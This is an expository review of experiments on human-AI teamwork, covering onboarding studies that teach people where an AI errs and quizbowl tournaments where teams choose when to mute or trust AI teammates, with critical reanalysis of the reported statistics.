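In the traffic-light study, 200 people in four groups of 50 judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. One group worked both with and without the AI. A second had onboarding on ten regions, then worked with the AI, both with and without on-screen recommendations to use or ignore it. A third had simpler onboarding, with practice examples and the right answers but no descriptions or recommended actions. The fourth had recommendations but no onboarding. Everyone judged 20 images in each condition.

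The other study used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. People answered 15 questions per condition, drawn from 14 subjects, and onboarding covered seven regions. The researchers left out the simpler onboarding to save money. Judging by the published standard errors, this study also probably had about 50 people per group.

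| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, after simpler onboarding | 80.4% | – |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic light task, people who had onboarding were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than people who used the AI without onboarding (the paper's introduction gives 5.2). The difference was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). The onboarding group also took less time per image, 5.9 seconds compared with 7.8.

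Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people learned something from the regions, because the simpler onboarding did not significantly raise accuracy. But accuracy differed by only 2.2 points between the two kinds of onboarding, which could easily be chance. People given the simpler version were still 3.2 points more accurate than people given no onboarding, so practice with feedback may account for more than half of the gain.

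The descriptions of the regions that people studied are also so broad that it is hard to credit them with teaching people where the AI was weak. One covers city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs. Another covers city streets and highways with typical traffic and no severe weather. Most of the ten would fit almost any picture taken from a car in a city. If people did learn where the AI was weak, they more likely learned it from the galleries of pictures or from their own mistakes.

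Even the groups without lessons had seen a card with the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image. It was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 86% of those with none. But a person has to find the traffic lights before they can tell which figure applies. Volunteers in the Stall Catchers study had the same problem with stalled blood vessels.

Onboarding made no difference on the exam questions. One possible reason, according to Mozannar and colleagues, is that GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone. If it was more accurate than them even in its weak subjects, they should have relied on its answers in those subjects too.

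The other reason is that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes showed that it had no good answer. For example, one explanation was that the question didn't specify which president it was about. People who read this could tell they should work out the answer themselves, without knowing the AI's weak subjects. They already scored slightly above the AI alone before any teaching.

People who saw recommendations without onboarding did 5.2 points worse on the exam questions than people who saw neither, and took six seconds longer per question. The paper's introduction presents this as a negative effect, but it was not significant at the usual level after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.10). If the harm is real, it may be because the recommendations led people to reject good answers. People given recommendations without onboarding chose the AI's answer 34% of the time, compared with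 40% for people without recommendations. On the traffic lights, the recommendations did no such harm, and people who saw them without onboarding scored almost as high as people who had onboarding alone.

### Learning the weak areas without scoring higher

The exam result could also mean that there was little to teach, that the descriptions were poor, or that the researchers measured the wrong thing. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* tests all three possibilities, starting with two measures of whether a group of questions is worth teaching about:

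coverage = the AI's mistakes in the group / all its mistakes

error ratio = the AI's mistakes in the group / its correct answers in the group

High coverage means a lesson about the group could prevent many mistakes, and a high error ratio means the AI is often wrong there. To see whether there were weak areas to teach, the researchers looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, where the AI is wrong at least one time in three. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, every subject met this threshold for GPT-3.5. Among the health questions, two subjects did, and they contained 37% of its mistakes.

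Better models may have fewer weak areas to teach. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, five skills met the threshold for a weak area in GPT-3.5, and they accounted for 38% of its mistakes. In GPT-4o, a later model, only one skill met the threshold, and it accounted for 11% of the mistakes.

The researchers then checked whether automatic methods could find the weak areas they had identified. For this comparison, they set IntegrAI to look only for groups of questions that the AI tends to get wrong. Another language model rated how closely each method's descriptions matched the known weak areas, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The ratings ignored any extra descriptions that matched no real weak area. IntegrAI's average was never above 3.25, while giving GPT-4o all the questions the AI had got wrong and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4. Poor descriptions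 could help explain why onboarding failed on the exam questions.

An error ratio also leaves out the user's own ability, which IntegrAI's gain includes. An AI with an error ratio of 0.5 on a group of questions gets two-thirds of them right. A person who would get only half of them right alone would do worse by following a rule not to use the AI for that group.

To test the third possibility, the researchers repeated the teaching with descriptions and questions from the exam study, but didn't ask people to answer the questions. For each of 20 questions, the 20 participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the AI, wouldn't use it or were unsure. They then studied descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the AI would be wrong, and the average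 improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009).

This measure reflects knowledge of the AI's competence more directly than a joint score does, because a person can recognise a question the AI will get wrong and still not know the answer. But everyone received the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Participants could also have improved by choosing "uncertain" less often, if the researchers counted that as a wrong prediction.

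The improvement was also uneven. Accuracy in predicting the AI's failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. With 20 questions spread over 14 subjects, each of these figures probably depends on one or two questions. In the four subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit. For example, a machine learning question could easily seem to fit a description that covers "mathematical and quantitative questions".

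### Telling people about a general limitation

Onboarding can also disclose a limitation that applies to the whole system. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their skin-lesion study of 418 UK adults. Participants received one of five kinds of onboarding:

| Onboarding | What people saw in advance |
|---|---|
| Low information | No examples |
| Positive | Two examples where the AI was confident |
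| Negative | Two examples where it was not confident |
| Full disclosure | One example of each |
| Limitation | One example of each, and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output |

They then rated 15 predictions on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers combined the ratings of trust and trustworthiness and analysed estimated accuracy separately. Each person saw one of five sets of cases.

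People who had learned about the limitation trusted the predictions more than the low-information group did. They rated both trust and accuracy about six points higher, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI. They had noticed the warning, scoring 3.99 out of 5 on questions that checked for it, compared with 3.40 for everyone else. Perhaps a developer who admits a weakness seems more honest, but the study didn't test this. On a questionnaire about the system as a whole, the difference disappeared after the adjustments.

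The warning may not have caused the increase, because the limitation group also saw two examples that the low-information group did not. The full-disclosure group is a better comparison because it differed from the limitation group only in the warning. The increase over that group was only two or three points and was not significant.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by calculating how far people's ratings were from six measures of the AI's performance. They conclude that disclosing limitations was the only kind of onboarding that reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual cases. "Reliably" is a strong word for this, because the limitation and low-information groups differed significantly on only three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The limitation group gave higher ratings, so it was closer to the measures that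 were above people's ratings and further from those that were below. On the simplest measure, the share of correct predictions in the cases people saw, average trust did not differ significantly from the true figure in any of the five groups.

The warning also gave people no way to tell which predictions to doubt, because it showed that small changes to an image can matter but not which lesions the AI tends to misjudge. It could therefore mainly raise or lower trust in all of the predictions at once, which brought no benefit in the worked example near the beginning.

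The researchers expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the type of onboarding. They couldn't fit a reliable model of how calibration itself changed, so the study is only weak evidence that participants learned nothing. Participants also had little to learn from, because only the researchers knew which predictions were right.

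The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, and the onboarding explained another 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that experience with the system matters more than information in advance, but some of the difference comes from how they measured calibration. Suppose two people rate their trust in every prediction at 70, and the AI is right on 70% of one person's cases and 50% of the other's. The first person is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 20 points, although neither has reacted to the cases. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the onboarding another 5.4%.

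## Quiz players deciding when to use an AI teammate

In Mozannar's experiment with Wikipedia questions, people had to decide whether to let the AI answer without first seeing its answer. Most other experiments showed people the answer and let them follow or override it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes handing over a whole task from taking advice, because the system may also plan and act for the user. Someone who delegates in advance also lacks an answer they might have been able to check, so they have only their beliefs about how good the system is at that kind of task.

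Those beliefs affect what people do. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people relied on an AI mainly according to how accurate they thought it was, and carried some of that belief over to unrelated tasks. Trust also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) trusted an AI agent least with an email task, where they might not be able to undo what it did, and most when it only made a recommendation.

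In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed both decisions in the same 23 experienced players of quizbowl, a trivia game.

### How the games worked

The players formed nine teams and played 24 games in two tournaments, one in person and one online. Each team drafted two AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents, knowing them only by nicknames such as "Magicarp". Outside developers had built the agents from language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. The agents' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

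Each game had 20 "tossup" questions. A moderator read out clues, starting with the hardest, and any human or AI could interrupt, or "buzz", with an answer. A right answer earned ten points. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost five points and ended the whole team's chance at that question. The agents buzzed by themselves, so their teammates couldn't review their answers first. A team's only control was to mute an agent before a question, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

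A team that wins a tossup gets a three-part bonus question, worth ten points a part. The humans first agree on an unscored answer without help. They then see each agent's answer, confidence score and written explanation, even if they have muted that agent, and give their final answer.

### Choosing and muting agents in advance

Muting is a bet on how competent an agent is. If an agent is right on a share *p* of its buzzes, and we ignore the bonus questions, each buzz earns on average

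10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5 points.

The agents were right on 70.6% of their buzzes and humans on 80%, so an agent's buzz earned about 5.6 points on average and a human's earned 7. Muting an average agent therefore raises the team's expected score only if its human teammates would buzz on at least four in five of the questions it would have taken. But if an agent is right only 40% of the time in some subject, its buzzes there earn one point on average, and muting it helps if the humans would buzz on more than one in seven of those questions. A team can therefore gain a lot from knowing an agent's weak subjects.

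The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more on tossups by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. These teams got 79% of the gain possible for someone who knew every question and buzz beforehand. The estimate is rough, because nobody can know whether a human would have got a question right after an agent's early mistake. The ninth team, a strong one, muted its agents too readily and lost points they would have won.

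Teams were worse at choosing when to mute an agent. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came 9.8 questions too soon on average, about half a game. Gor and colleagues also report that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, which is impossible if the other figures are right. Even if the late decisions had been barely late, the average could be at most 1.8 questions early. The average decision may actually have come 3.4 questions late. Some delay is reasonable, since a team has no reason to mute an agent until it has seen the agent make mistakes.

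An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it, but a single bad mistake could be enough. One agent buzzed on a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's teammates immediately asked to mute it.

### What the teams knew about subjects

The share of agents that teams muted ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the game's theme. Teams muted up to 30% more on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning. *2025 Competition Results*, from QANTA, which organised the tournaments, lists the music and spatial-reasoning questions among the three hardest sets for AI. Teams tended to let the agents answer on literature and military history, where the agents did well.

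This is the study's best evidence that people learned where an AI is competent, but it is incomplete. Gor and colleagues do not compare the agents' accuracy in each subject with the teams' decisions, or report how often adoption decisions were right in each subject. They also did not ask players how good they thought each agent was at each subject. A team that mutes an agent during a music game may have concluded that it is bad at music, or may just have seen it get three questions wrong. To tell these apart, researchers could bring music back in a later game and see whether the team mutes the agent before it makes any new mistakes.

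The draft gives clearer evidence about overall competence. Teams started with no information about the agents but came to prefer the better ones. The rank correlation between teams' preferences and the points the agents earned was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online, though the online result was not statistically significant with only eight agents. The in-person players talked about the agents more, so some may have learned from other teams' experience. These correlations only measure how well teams judged each agent overall, and a team could rank all eight correctly without knowing what any of them was bad at.

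### Adopting an answer after seeing it

On the bonus questions, the teams did better than either the humans or the agents alone.

| Who had the right answer | Share of bonus parts |
|---|---|
| Humans before seeing the agents' answers | 42.6% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.2% |
| At least one of the two agents | 77.5% |
| The humans or at least one agent | 80.5% |
| The team's final answer | 81.4% |

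The final figure is slightly higher than the one above it because teams sometimes worked out an answer that neither they nor the agents had given at first. This is an unusually good result. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone.

However, the comparison probably makes the teams look better than they were. Their first answers didn't count and they knew help was coming, so 42.6% may understate how well they could do alone. The best agent answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a team that always had that agent and copied it might have done nearly as well, but the draft prevented this by spreading the agents among the teams. The question writers had also tried to find questions on which humans and AI have different weaknesses, which gives a team more to gain from combining them.

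Teams gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one in only 1.5% of the cases where this could happen, and failed to accept a right answer from an agent in 3.7%. In about half of all cases, though, the humans had no answer or weren't confident in it. They then took an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. A team with no answer of its own has little reason to reject an agent's, which helps keep the 3.7% rate low.

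Jordan Boyd-Graber, one of the researchers, says in Carroll (2026), *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, that the worst case is when humans had the answer and still gave in to the AI. QANTA describes a bonus question whose answer was Luxembourg City. Teams had discussed Luxembourg, but the agents drew them away from it by suggesting Bonn and Brussels. However, the error rates show that teams more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting the AI when it was right.

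Teams made that opposite mistake most often when an agent appeared to confirm their wrong answer. If one agent agreed with the humans' wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams kept the wrong answer 60.7% of the time. This figure comes from only about 30 cases, and the paper's introduction gives it as 57.6%.

### Agreement, explanations and confidence

One of the researchers, who knew the game well, watched recordings of the tournaments and noted why teams changed their answers.

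| What the team went by | Share of changes | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the agents | 54.8% | 100% |
| The humans' own knowledge of the subject | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| An agent's explanation | 4.4% | 85.7% |
| An agent's confidence score | 2.2% | 52.3% |
| An agent's reputation | 2.0% | 69.2% |
| Nothing in particular | 1.5% | 31.2% |

The 100% figure leaves out cases where neither the humans nor the agents had the right answer, so two agents who agree can still be wrong. Several agents also used the same underlying models, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

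Of these reasons, reputation is the closest to a belief about competence, but teams hardly ever mentioned it. They cited their own knowledge more than fifteen times as often. Reputation probably mattered more than the table suggests, because teams had already used it to choose their agents. They may also have trusted one agent more without saying so.

Explanations look much more useful than confidence scores, but 2.2% of the changes is only about a dozen decisions. Also, different developers had built the tournament's agents, so a confidence score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When the humans and the AI disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher confidence was little better than chance.

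In one game, Magicarp agreed with the humans' answer with 95% confidence, while the other agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the second because it cited the text of the question, and switched to that answer, which was correct. In general, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues.

Gor and colleagues caution that they only observed these decisions and did not vary the explanations or scores. Confident agents may write better explanations or be answering easier questions. An explanation that cites a clue may come from an agent that has recognised the answer, in which case the humans might also have recognised the answer once they saw it.

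The researchers also measured 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted that an agent was right and which predicted that humans would choose its answer. Humans tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotation marks or repeated the question's words. The best predictors of a right answer were GPT-4o's ratings of the explanation, including how well it showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). Only one feature, whether the explanation cited specific clues as evidence, was among the best predictors of both.

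This suggests that people relied partly on how an explanation looked. But GPT-4o may have rated some explanations highly because it recognised the right answer, which a player who didn't know the answer couldn't have done. The 76% is also only about 17 points higher than the score from always predicting that the agent was right, which would have been about 59%.

### Whether teams got better with practice

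Over the rounds, teams became better at choosing the right answer when their agents disagreed, with their success rate rising from 27.1% to 87.5%. Gor and colleagues take this as evidence that the teams learned to tell good answers from bad ones.

The starting figure is odd, because when one of two agents is right, picking between them at random would succeed half the time. The early rounds may have had unusually misleading questions or too few cases to give a stable figure. The themes also changed from round to round, and teams could draft better agents as they learned more about the agents available. Any of these could account for part of the rise.

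Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't show what players learned from the explanations. Players read an agent's explanations during the bonuses and then decided whether to let it buzz on later tossups, so an explanation that revealed the agent was weak on music could have led them to mute it. Gor and colleagues did not test this. They could have hidden the explanations from some teams and compared how well those teams and the others muted and drafted agents afterwards.

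A follow-up could also compare kinds of clue. The next tournament's clues may include photographs, maps and diagrams, according to *QANTA 2026*, an announcement by TRAILS, an American institute for trustworthy AI.

### Novices and experts in an earlier quiz

In an earlier quizbowl experiment, *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) did vary what players saw. They recruited 40 quizbowl enthusiasts (experts) and 40 online workers (novices), and analysed 30 from each group after dropping those who answered very few questions. Using a set of 160 new questions, they collected 1,983 answers from the experts and 600 from the novices. The AI updated its suggestions every four words but could not buzz. The human decided when to interrupt and what to answer, so this experiment covers adoption but not delegation.

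The AI looked for the Wikipedia page or old quiz question that best matched the clues so far. Players could see up to three displays:

- a list of its ten best guesses, each with a score
- a passage from the text it had matched, which the researchers called evidence
- highlights on the words in the question that had produced the match

The researchers randomly turned each display on or off for every question, giving eight combinations. The highlights and evidence were faithful explanations because they showed the actual basis of the AI's answer. The explanations in the 2026 tournament came from language models and were not guaranteed to be faithful.

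Highlights improved experts' accuracy most, while evidence improved novices' accuracy most. The list of scored guesses was less useful than the highlights. Seeing highlights and evidence together gave experts an extra benefit but not novices, possibly because novices had too much to read in the time available.

These results come from a statistical model that adjusts for how early each player buzzed. The displays made people buzz earlier, so this adjustment may remove part of their effect. Feng and Boyd-Graber also note that they didn't track players' eyes, so they can't tell how much of any improvement came from players using a display.

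Novices buzzed much later than experts without any display but at about the same point with one, although they were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the AI too much and couldn't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones as well as experts could. Buzzing earlier can be reasonable, because good help lets a player answer sooner, and novices did get more questions right early on. But they played alone, with no opponent to beat to the buzzer, so they had less reason to hurry than the experts. Because of this difference, knowledge of trivia may not be the only reason the two groups behaved differently.

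On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw the evidence answered correctly before the halfway point, while nobody without it answered correctly until 72% of the way through. But experts could be wrong about the AI too. On another question, the AI correctly suggested Copernicus and showed a passage about the book and preface mentioned in the clue. The passage included the words "was not actually by him", and three experts rejected the answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the "not" confused them, although it referred only to who had written the preface.
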